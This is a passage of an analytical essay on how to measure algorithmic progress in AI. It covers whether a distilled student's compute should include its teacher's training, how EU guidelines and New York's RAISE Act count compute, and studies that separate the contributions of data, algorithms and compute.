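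A fair substitute would be the cheapest model that does at least as well as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the same version of the index. Many models now do better. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp ranked 10th of 142 models on Epoch AI's own capabilities index at release and now ranks 100th of 242, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page. Some of the newer models are small. The programmer Simon Willison noted in August 2026 that Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion parameters, scored 52, level with a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

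A small model can still take a lot of compute to train. If Qwen 3.8 27B uses all of its parameters for every token and trained on 36 trillion tokens, as the Qwen3 models did, it took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. To fall within Scher's interval at all, it would need to have trained on fewer than 12 trillion tokens. Scher's central figure corresponds to a much smaller training run, such as one with 3 billion active parameters and about 10 trillion tokens. The forecast's outcome depends on whether a model of that size has matched DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and finding out will require reliable compute estimates for small 2026 models.

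### Catching up without overtaking

Even if Scher's rates are right, they don't imply that a developer with little compute can take the lead. In an April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considered whether labs with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete with them. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

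A gain in efficiency narrows the gap between a smaller lab and a larger one only if it helps the smaller lab more. New algorithms may not do this, because large labs can run more experiments and pay more for researchers, and some inventions save more compute at larger scale. Copying methods can help either lab, since the leaders can also read what smaller labs publish. Copying a method also helps only once the lab has finished a new training run, and if that run takes three months, the leaders have three more months to improve.

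Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, favours the smaller lab because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. How much compute it saves depends on the test. When DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers, they matched models with several times more pretraining compute on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and at least hundreds of times more on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Epoch AI suspects that narrow tests like these exaggerate the benefit. For broader sets of benchmarks, it points to Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with six times fewer tokens. Olmo 3's developers also made other improvements, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving there. Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation reduces compute several-fold but probably not tenfold.

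The saving also shrinks as the student gets smaller. R1, which uses 37 billion parameters per token, solved 79.8% of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition. Students with 32 billion, 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters solved 72.6%, 55.5% and 28.9%. On the easier MATH problems, the 7-billion-parameter student still solved 92.8%, compared with R1's 97.3%. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. A lab that wants a good reasoning model would probably also have to spend compute on its own large-scale reinforcement learning, which a teacher's outputs can't replace.

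Catching up is still useful despite these limits, since a lab that has drawn level can more easily overtake later with an invention of its own. But the limits affect how to read a rate like 16× a year. Help from a teacher lowers a model's compute once. If every model on one of Scher's lines had received the same help, the slope would be the same as if none had. The line gets steeper only when the later models had more help than the earlier ones, which is likely when it starts with GPT-4 and ends with a small model from 2025. If the last model on a one-year line needed five times less compute because of its teacher, and the first had no teacher, a measured fall of 16× would leave only about 3× for all other improvements.

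## The view that compute spent on earlier models should be charged

When a newer model's low compute figure depends on a teacher, a researcher can correct for this by adding the teacher's compute to the student's. If a student could not exist without its teacher, its own figure is not evidence that the capability needs only that much compute. If every existing model disappeared, a developer with only enough compute for the student's final run could not rebuild the student.

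DistilBERT is an early language model distilled from a larger one, BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the compute used to train BERT. Counting only the final training run, that is a 33-fold reduction in compute. But anyone who wanted DistilBERT and had no BERT would have needed 103% of BERT's compute, because they would have had to train BERT first. BERT started from random weights, so its figure covers the whole training process, while DistilBERT's 3% covers only the last step.

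Casper and colleagues add an argument about incentives. Once a low figure brings some benefit, such as staying below a legal threshold, developers have a reason to move compute out of the final run. Casper and colleagues call the easiest way to do this the "distillation loophole": train a large teacher, distil it, and report only the student. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the compute for R1, from which V3 had partly learned. (The example is messier than it sounds, because DeepSeek built the R1 it released on V3's own base model.)

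### Charging in full, in part or by share

Everyone who wants to charge for earlier models counts the student's own training. They differ over how much of the teacher's compute to add.

Charging a student model for all of its teacher's compute measures how much compute a capability takes starting from nothing. That matters to a government that wants to build its own models and expects no access to anyone else's. It is also the strictest test of whether methods have improved, because moving compute from the final run to an earlier one doesn't lower the total. The drawback is that a student's total always includes its teacher's, so if the teacher is on the researcher's list, the student can never set a record for the least compute at a score both have reached. In practice, charging in full gives much the same trend as leaving distilled models out, and neither method would show a real improvement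 in distillation.

Charging only for generating and labelling data answers a different question, which is how much compute a developer needs today given the models that already exist. It suits forecasts of catch-up better than a strict final-run count does, because it includes the compute for running the teacher. How much this adds varies enormously:

- For phi-4, a Microsoft model, generating the synthetic data with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, by Epoch AI's estimate. Adding it would turn a tenfold saving into an eightfold one. Epoch AI calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case among language models.
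- For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself, choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on that move about 10¹¹, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre. Counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the total.
- For Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, one stage of post-training used a copy of the model to score pairs of answers. Erben and colleagues put that whole stage, scoring included, at about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute for the original model.

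Generation could therefore matter a great deal for models that learn by trial and error, where producing the examples takes most of the compute. Public data are not much help in measuring it. Epoch AI counts pretraining and post-training in its own estimates but not synthetic data, so the figures Scher took from its database also omit generation.

Charging each student an amortised share of its teacher's compute gives the average compute per model when developers keep reusing their teachers. A lab planning a family of models needs this number. If DistilBERT were BERT's only student, it would be charged 103% of BERT's compute, which is all of BERT's compute plus 3% for its own training. With two students that each took 3% to train, each would be charged 53%, and with ten, 13%.

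Dividing the teacher's training compute among its students gives the same result as counting all of it when there is only one student, and approaches counting only generation compute as the number of students grows. Much of the disagreement over the three rules is therefore about how many models should share the teacher's training compute, and the right number depends on what the researcher wants to know.

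Erben and colleagues explain why nobody can yet divide a teacher's compute among its students by how much it contributed to each, rather than evenly. Even if every developer published every detail of its training, it would be very hard to measure how much the compute spent on a helper model improved the data it produced. There is also no accepted way to convert a student's gain in benchmark points into FLOP. Epoch AI's comparison of GPT-4o with o1 shows how loosely compute and scores are related. The extra training for o1 probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, yet together with longer thinking at answer time it raised the score on the GPQA science questions from 48% to 77%. Epoch AI concludes that the same compute spent on more pretraining would have changed almost nothing, but a plain sum of FLOP counts both kinds of training equally.

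### Counting what the developer spent

Casper and colleagues' first principle is that a developer should count all the compute it spent upstream of the final system, including on curating data and training teachers. They would also count operations that were not strictly necessary, such as the multiplications by zero in some training methods. Their second principle exempts free, openly available resources, partly because records of how people made them are often inconsistent and partly because anyone can already use them.

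This second principle could open a new loophole, since a developer could publish a half-finished model and then leave its compute out of the count. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators still count the compute for anything the developer released within, say, six months before the project began. They also treat formally collaborating companies as one developer, so partners can't split a project and each report only a part.

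Under these principles, the compute charged for distillation depends on how the developer got access to the teacher. A developer that trained its own teacher counts the teacher's compute in full. One that buys answers from another company counts the FLOP of the queries it paid for, which it has to estimate from the price and the market value of compute. One that downloads a free teacher counts only the compute for running it.

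Charging a lab for a teacher's compute only if the lab owns the teacher makes sense for a regulator who wants to know which companies command large resources. It is a poor way to measure algorithmic progress, because two labs could run the same training recipe on the same data, get the same student, and report compute figures thousands of times apart just because one of them owned the teacher.

### Where written rules draw the line

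Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models need closer oversight, so they have had to define what counts as training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its developer, if the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A recital in the Act includes pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning in this total, but doesn't specify how far back to count.

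Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not legally binding, developers should generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate any non-public synthetic data they trained on. Discarded samples count too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten counts the compute for all 100. If the developer started from existing weights, or merged several sets of weights, they also count the compute that produced those weights.

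The guidelines then list what developers may leave out, including "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation", compute for reward models (which score answers during reinforcement learning), and compute for research that only taught the staff something. Developers may also leave out compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be impossible to tell such data from other public text. As written, the guidelines would allow a developer to lower its count by publishing its synthetic data. Casper and colleagues' six-month rule would block this sort of move.

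The EU AI Office's draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), did not include the exemption for teachers in its counting section. It would have counted activities that were part of training or "directly feeding into" it, and it named synthetic data and reused parameters but did not mention distillation teachers. Casper and colleagues read the draft as covering teachers and praised it for that. The final text includes the exemption, which is closer to the view of Erben and colleagues, who recommended counting only the compute for running a teacher whose own training has finished.

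Erben and colleagues reached this conclusion because they would count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on that model's current state. Generating ordinary synthetic data meets neither condition, because a developer could use the data to train any number of other models, much like a book. Erben and colleagues acknowledged that the Act's text suggests counting this compute, and the Commission did count it, at least when the data is private.

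The students that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers show how much these choices matter. The largest mentioned so far has 32 billion parameters and started as a Qwen2.5 checkpoint. The table assumes that DeepSeek trained it on one pass through the 4 billion tokens of answers, and that Alibaba trained the checkpoint on 18 trillion tokens, as it did the 72-billion-parameter version.

| Compute | FLOP | Generation only | EU guidelines | Developer's own spending | Everything |
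|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the student | 8 × 10²⁰ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating R1's answers | 3 × 10²⁰ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training the Qwen checkpoint | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Training R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |

The EU guidelines and Casper and colleagues' principles give similar totals for the student, but they count different earlier models. Under the guidelines, the total includes the compute spent on the checkpoint, because the student inherited its weights, but not the compute spent on R1. Casper and colleagues would include R1, because DeepSeek paid for it, and leave out the checkpoint, which Alibaba gave away. If everything counts, the student took nearly twice as much compute as R1, a stronger model. If only generation counts, the student's total is thousands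 of times smaller than it is under the guidelines or the principles.

The EU's line is hard to defend as a measure of what the student needed, since the student depended on both R1 and the checkpoint. It is easier to defend on practical grounds. A developer knows which weights it loaded and can estimate the compute used to train them, whereas the owner of a commercial teacher may never have published the teacher's compute. The threshold also isn't the only safeguard, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

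The guidelines use a separate test for who is responsible for a modified model. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new one, and takes on the legal duties of a provider, if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The test is relative because passing the same data through a larger model takes more compute. DeepSeek's fine-tuning run took less than a thousandth of the compute behind the Qwen checkpoint, so it would be far below the limit. The European Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the test and that it is mainly meant for the future.

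SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, would have set one compute threshold for new models and another for further training of models it already covered, as Casper and colleagues describe. The appeal of a second threshold is that a little further training can change a strong model's abilities a lot, which a single large total would hide.

New York came closest to counting a teacher's compute toward its student's. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This clause counted a student as a frontier model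 because its teacher was one, without adding the teacher's compute to the student's, so nobody had to estimate the teacher's compute or decide how many students shared it.

Amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed its dollar threshold and distillation clause and followed the definition in California's current frontier AI law, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A distilled model no longer falls under the law merely because its teacher does. The main obligations now depend on the size of the company, with a cut-off of $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer that distils its own models will usually be covered because of its teacher, so the change matters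 more for companies that distil someone else's.

### Objections to charging

Teacher models often had teachers themselves, so any point at which to stop counting looks arbitrary. GPT-4o helped to train phi-4, and GPT-4o presumably learned from some text that earlier models had written. A researcher who tried to count all the way back would soon run out of records.

The earlier links add relatively little, however, because training runs have grown so fast. The compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. If each teacher learned from a model that was a year older and took a quarter of the compute, the whole chain comes to 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or 4/3 of the last teacher's compute. A researcher who counts only that teacher therefore misses at most a quarter of the total, which is small next to the uncertainty in most compute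 estimates. The sum could be larger if a model had several teachers of similar size, but a researcher could still stop when the next link is too small to change the answer. Erben and colleagues similarly propose that regulators could let developers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total.

Compute is harder to count when two models each contributed to the other. V3 learned from an early version of R1, and the released R1 started from V3's base weights, so adding up the figures for named models could count the same pretraining run twice. The researcher has to trace individual dated runs instead.

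Double counting also arises when a researcher adds up the compute of different models. If two students in the invented example shared one teacher and each carried its full compute, their totals would add up to about 10²⁵ FLOP, twice what developers had used. This would badly distort an estimate of how much compute a country or company had used, but it does not affect a comparison of one student with one older model. Researchers can avoid the problem by counting every run once, or by giving each student an amortised share of the teacher's compute and leaving those shares out of the teacher's own entry. For merged models, Erben and colleagues recommend counting a shared base model once, then adding the compute specific to each branch.

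They are more lenient about combining separately trained models into a mixture of experts. If ten models each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, they would by default count the combination as 10²⁵, the largest single figure, instead of 10²⁶, because combining models tends to pool existing abilities more than it creates new ones. They admit that a developer could use this to hide compute. The Commission's guidelines instead include the compute used to train every model in the combination.

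To the extent that a lab trains a teacher in order to make students, the teacher's compute is part of the plan from the start, and a competitor copying the whole plan would have to spend it too. Epoch AI notes that leading labs increasingly distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, as Meta did when it trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth. Supporters of a final-run count would say that training another student adds nothing to the compute already spent on the teacher. That is correct, but leaving out the teacher's compute for this reason assumes the teacher would have been trained anyway. Even a customer who only buys a teacher's answers probably pays for a little of its training through the price.

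The last problem is serious but affects only amortised charging. Dividing a teacher's compute by the number of students known so far changes old results as that number grows, and it also biases the trend. A teacher released in 2023 has had three years to gain students, while one released this summer has had a few months. The newest students therefore carry the largest shares, and progress looks slower than it was.

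The researcher could count each teacher's students over the same period, such as the first year after the teacher's release. That makes old and new teachers comparable, though the researcher would have to wait until the newest teachers had been out for a year to calculate their figures. The researcher would still miss students whose developers never said where their data came from.

Reporting the compute for the final run, data generation and the teacher's training separately would help more than any choice of divisor, because readers could apply whichever rule fits their question and update the divisor later. Casper and colleagues want developers to file itemised reports that list each activity, its compute, and the reasons for any estimate or exemption, much as companies report their finances to regulators. They consider it a real drawback that such reports could expose sensitive information.

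## The view that outside data is a separate input

Counting upstream compute still misses outside data that took almost no compute to make, such as photographs that people took and captioned for their own reasons. If only the final run were counted, any gain from the photographs would look like the result of better methods, and a from-scratch rule would exclude the models that used them.

The alternative is to split progress between compute, algorithms and data. The best reason is that the three inputs have different limits. A developer with enough money can buy more compute, and anyone can reuse a published algorithm for free. But someone has to collect or make data, and the supply of text that people have written is finite. A forecaster who counts better data as algorithmic progress assumes that gains from data can continue as long as researchers have ideas.

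The size of the measured gains is another reason to treat outside data as a separate input. In an Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between them, yet their designs aren't very different. Ho thinks better data explains most of the discrepancy. He credits the best argument for this to Beren Millidge, who points to the shift from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic text. Ho isn't fully convinced, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data also found very fast progress.

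### Dividing the credit for image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, the source of the tenfold difference between target scores, gave data a term of its own. They fitted a formula to published results on ImageNet, using top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which a model's first guess is right:

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

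D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

C is effective compute and D is effective data. Compute and images are measured as multiples of AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and 1.28 million images, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each term has its own yearly trend, so better algorithms can get more out of each FLOP, more out of each image, or both.

For AlexNet, σ(C) is 0.71 and σ(D) is 0.86. Their product gives a predicted accuracy of 61%, close to the 63% that AlexNet reached. Ten times as many images would raise the prediction to 62%, and ten times the compute would raise it to 66%. Because the two factors multiply, no amount of compute could raise the prediction above 86% with AlexNet's images and the methods of 2012.

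The halving time comes from the ratio of two coefficients, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Here the ratio is 0.159/0.154, so required compute falls by a factor of e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, each year and halves about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamplings of their data and got an average halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The yearly trend in the use of images was too small to distinguish from zero.

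Dividing the credit for an improvement among the inputs takes another step, because the formula isn't a simple sum. If a researcher turns AlexNet into a later model by updating the year, the compute and the images one at a time, the gain from each change depends on the order. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to average each input's contribution over all six possible orders.

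| Comparison | Fall in error (points) | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 23.7 | 64.9% | 35.1% | None |
| AlexNet to BiT-L | 24.2 | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 27.6 | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet50 to BiT-L | 10.4 | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNet50 to ViT-e | 13.8 | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 10.0 | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

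BiT-L and ViT-e are large models that Google pretrained on outside images. Data contributed about 4.1 accuracy points between AlexNet and ViT-e, and 3.5 between ResNet50 and ViT-e. These amounts are close because AlexNet and ResNet50 used the same number of images, so all the growth in data came after ResNet50. Data makes up a much larger share of the gain when the comparison starts from ResNet50, mostly because the total gain is smaller.

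The data shares are also the least certain part of the result. There were too few models to estimate the effect of extra images precisely, and a plain fit gave unrealistic values in about 5% of the resamplings. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added a mild assumption that pulled the coefficients towards zero.

### What a count of images misses

The data term counts images but doesn't measure label quality. If a teacher relabels ImageNet and a student trains on the new labels, the number of images stays at 1.28 million. The compute term covers only the student's own training. Any gain from the teacher therefore ends up in the yearly trend or the random error. If teachers become more common over time, the trend includes their contribution, which then looks like algorithmic progress. Around AlexNet's level, a year of algorithmic progress adds a little under three accuracy points, so a three-point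 gain from a teacher would look like about a year of progress.

Erdil and Besiroglu excluded models that came from architecture search and later re-implementations of old models, but they don't mention excluding student models. If a teacher model labelled new photographs, the data term would rise as much as if people had labelled them.

Erdil and Besiroglu don't specify whether the compute for a fine-tuned model includes its pretraining, but their results suggest that it does. Compute and compute-saving algorithms both contribute to C, so the ratio of their Shapley shares should roughly match the ratio of their contributions. For the step from AlexNet to BiT-L, those shares are 47.2% and 35.9%, respectively. If BiT-L came seven or eight years after AlexNet, it must have taken roughly 13,000 to 52,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, or around 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning on ImageNet would take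 far less than that, so the figure almost certainly includes pretraining.

If so, the formula charges a model in full for the checkpoint it started from and nothing for its teacher.

### Separating data from algorithms in language models

The amount of data is harder to separate from compute in language models than in image classifiers. An image classifier can train on the same photographs many times, but a language model usually trains on most of its text once, so doubling the text doubles the compute needed to train a model of a given size. For language models, the input that is separate from compute is therefore mainly the choice of text.

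Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much algorithms can explain. Ho and colleagues' halving time of eight months implies a gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models and varied five kinds of component, including the optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) and the way the model represents word order. Most changes saved less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs, an older network design, to Transformers, saved 7.9×, compared with the 21.7× predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

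Most of the remaining gain seems to depend on scale. The more compute a developer uses, the larger the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM. Extrapolated to a typical large run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, this switch accounts for 352×. A 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between parameters and data adds 3.7×, and everything else adds 2.6×. The total is about 3,360×. (Older discussions quote 6,930×, from an earlier version of the paper.)

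That is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues list data as only one possible cause of the gap, along with better tokenizers, smaller inventions they didn't test, and errors in their own extrapolation. Extrapolation errors alone could account for the whole gap. Their experiments were tens of thousands of times smaller than the runs they extrapolated to, and changing the measured difference in scaling between Transformers and LSTMs by 25% either way gives a total as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×.

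They ran no experiments on data. They judged from other studies that better data saved at most about 3×, and called this highly uncertain. Their measure may also understate the effect of better data, because it is based on how well a model predicts text. Training on carefully chosen explanations of mathematics might raise a model's exam scores a lot without making it much better at predicting ordinary web pages.

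Scale also makes it harder to separate algorithmic progress from compute. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate by that comparison is zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI systems that speed up AI research, accepts that past gains were larger in large runs but suggests that researchers may have chosen such algorithms because they were scaling up anyway. In that case, a field with a fixed compute budget might have found different improvements.

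### Training old and new recipes on old and new text

A direct way to separate data from algorithms is to train models with every combination of old and new methods and old and new text, using the same compute for each. Patel and Han (2026) did this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, with one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections range from OpenWebText (pages linked from Reddit) to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than on prediction error, which depends on the text a model trained on.

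At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data cut the compute needed to match the 2019 baseline by 12.0×, and the newest recipe cut it by 3.7×. By this measure, data contributed more than three times as much as algorithms. Patel and Han also concluded that the two gains were mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

The separate compute savings from recipe and data don't multiply to the combined saving. Patel and Han report that recipe and data together improved efficiency by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. If the separate gains were independent, the total would be 12.0 × 3.7, or 44×. Either part of the gain they credited to data overlaps with the gain they credited to recipes, or the estimates are noisy. Both explanations are plausible, since some of the figures are extrapolated and the benchmark scores vary between runs.

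Patel and Han acknowledge limits to their result. Their runs were far smaller than commercial ones, and better filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. Much of the work on model design has gone into making huge training runs possible, and a small test can't measure that benefit. They also didn't test synthetic data, so the experiment doesn't include teacher models generating text for student models.

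Filtering can also use upstream compute. Some newer collections rely on a classifier that was trained to recognise useful text and then run over the web. Patel and Han counted only the final training run, so the 12.0× excludes any compute used for filtering.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) gives a rougher estimate of the same split. Nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests but cost about $73 to train, compared with roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might consist of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software tuned to the hardware, and 8× from better data. He more or less admits that these are guesses chosen to multiply to the right total, but the 8× for data is not far from Patel and Han's 12.0×.

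### Distillation and the falling price of a fixed score

Better data can also lower the cost of using a model by letting a smaller model do the same work. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the price of a given benchmark score by about 3× a year. Its definition of algorithmic progress, given in a footnote, includes better training data and distillation. The 3× figure applies only to models that offered the best score for their price when they came out. Among all open models tested on the GPQA science questions, prices show no clear fall after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

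Byrnes proposes that distillation is the main reason for the 3×. As the largest models improve, so do the small models that learn from them, so a small model can reach a score that used to require a larger one. In Gundlach and Lynch's data, the price of reaching the highest GPQA scores fell 31× a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7×. They suggest that one reason could be heavier use of distillation or mixture-of-experts designs in the stronger models.

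A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that distillation should produce one large jump and then stop, because once every small model has a teacher, small models should improve only as fast as large ones. Byrnes answered with an example in which Alice distils Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters and Bob distils the stronger Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. The two students might score the same, because Bob's better teacher makes up for his model's smaller size. The price of running a model with that score would then have fallen, even though both students had teachers.

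Byrnes seems right that some of the growing benefit comes from the extra compute spent on the teachers, which reaches the student as data. Byrnes does not measure how much of the 3× this explains.

The answer affects forecasts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a paper on how fast AI could improve if it automated AI research, combines four estimates of efficiency progress and gives half the weight to the price-based one. Erdil and Besiroglu's nine-month halving time gets a sixth, as does the small part of the language-model gains that doesn't depend on scale. The paper treats the close match between price-based and training-based estimates as agreement. Byrnes thinks the match is a coincidence, because Ho and colleagues' rate mostly reflects the growing advantage of Transformers at scale, while the price-based estimate mostly reflects distillation. If he is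 right, half the weight goes to a gain that needs a stronger teacher, which the most capable model doesn't have.

### Large gains without a teacher

Another commenter on Byrnes's post, who said that Claude had written most of the comment, argued that the post gave algorithms too little credit. The commenter counted six algorithmic changes in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments and more than 40 in the field as a whole, including many in DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. One of them, an optimiser called Muon, supposedly cuts compute by about half on its own.

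A member of Gundlach's team replied that they were explaining progress only up to the first half of 2023, and that most of the commenter's examples came later. This answers the complaint about the paper but not the one about Byrnes, who used the paper to support a claim about progress up to 2026. Byrnes had allowed another factor of 2 for untested changes. In the revised post, the total for learning algorithms since 2018, excluding the Transformer, is about 10×.

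The same commenter gave an example of a large gain without distillation or synthetic data. In the commenter's own plot, DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models matched two 2023 families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a short passage. Gopher used about a tenth of the compute, despite its older and less efficient balance between parameters and data.

Byrnes replied that better text could explain this. Gopher's training collection included about 2.1 terabytes of books, roughly 20 times as much as in the collection used to train the other two families, and a large amount of news. The commenter attributed the difference to DeepMind being ahead of the other developers in 2021, which could mean better data, better methods or both. The oldest models also did best, which is the opposite of what we would expect if progress over time explained the difference.

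Even so, the example supports treating data separately. A teacher's compute can't explain Gopher's advantage, and neither can release dates and FLOP counts alone. But a single test on three families can't show how much of the tenfold difference came from the books.

### Data as a developer's own advantage

If some developers have much better data than others, a researcher can try to measure the advantage of each developer directly. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They explained each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with four terms:

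- The model's training compute.
- Progress shared by everyone, which depends on the release period.
- An advantage specific to the developer, which covers private techniques, high-quality datasets and teacher models.
- Whatever is left over, which is specific to the individual model.

Training compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores and the developer term for 14–18%. Nearly half of the variation was specific to individual models. Shared progress explained little of it, but cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024. All of that gain appeared between the first and second of the three release periods, so it isn't good evidence of a steady yearly rate.

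DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Part of Microsoft's lead may come from its Phi models, which Epoch AI cites as a good example of gains from synthetic data. But the developer term combines the effects of Microsoft's data, its engineering and any help from a teacher model, so they can't be separated.

Mertens and colleagues give a fine-tuned model the token count of its base model, so they generally count the compute used to train a checkpoint but not a teacher. This affects one of their main results, in which the least compute large developers needed to reach 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold. The reduction runs from Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which they put at about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. For a model with 4 billion parameters, that corresponds to only about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia made Minitron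 by removing parts of a larger model and training the remainder to imitate it, so the figure appears to cover only the last step and omit the larger model's pretraining. The analysis divides the 50-fold reduction about equally between shared progress and the developers' own advantages.

The analyses therefore put the same kinds of help in different places:

| Analysis | More data | Better data | A teacher's help |
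|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Data | Yearly trend or error | Yearly trend or error, unless it adds images |
| Gundlach and Fogelson's team | Compute | Unexplained gap | Not covered |
| Gundlach and Lynch's team | Algorithms | Algorithms | Algorithms |
| Patel and Han | Compute | Data | Not tested |
| Mertens and colleagues | Compute | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer |

People also disagree in principle about how to classify machine-made data. One of Byrnes's commenters would count it as an algorithmic gain because better algorithms produce it, citing AlphaGo Zero. Byrnes counts distillation as a data improvement. Both classifications leave out the compute used to make the data. AlphaGo Zero used most of its compute to play the games it learned from.

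A separate data term therefore works best for material that people made, such as photographs, books and expert answers, because it can't be expressed in FLOPs. If a model generated or labelled the data, researchers who use a separate term still have to decide whether to count that model's compute.

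## What extra images, pretraining and teachers did for image classifiers

Image classifiers are good for measuring the effect of extra images, pretraining and teachers, because developers often published figures for a network with and without them. The best-documented cases date from 2019 to 2021, when top-1 accuracy on ImageNet was still the standard score.

### Pretraining on 300 million images

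A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google, 2020) showed that this design could compete with the best older networks if it was first trained on a very large image collection. The paper's ViT-B model, which has 86 million parameters, reached 77.9% accuracy after training on ImageNet alone and 84.15% after pretraining on JFT-300M, a private Google collection.

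JFT-300M has about 230 times as many images as ImageNet. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), an earlier Google paper that used the same collection, reports around 300 million images in 18,291 classes. An automatic pipeline assigned the labels, and roughly a fifth of them are wrong. So even a collection of ordinary photographs can depend on earlier computation that the FLOP count leaves out.

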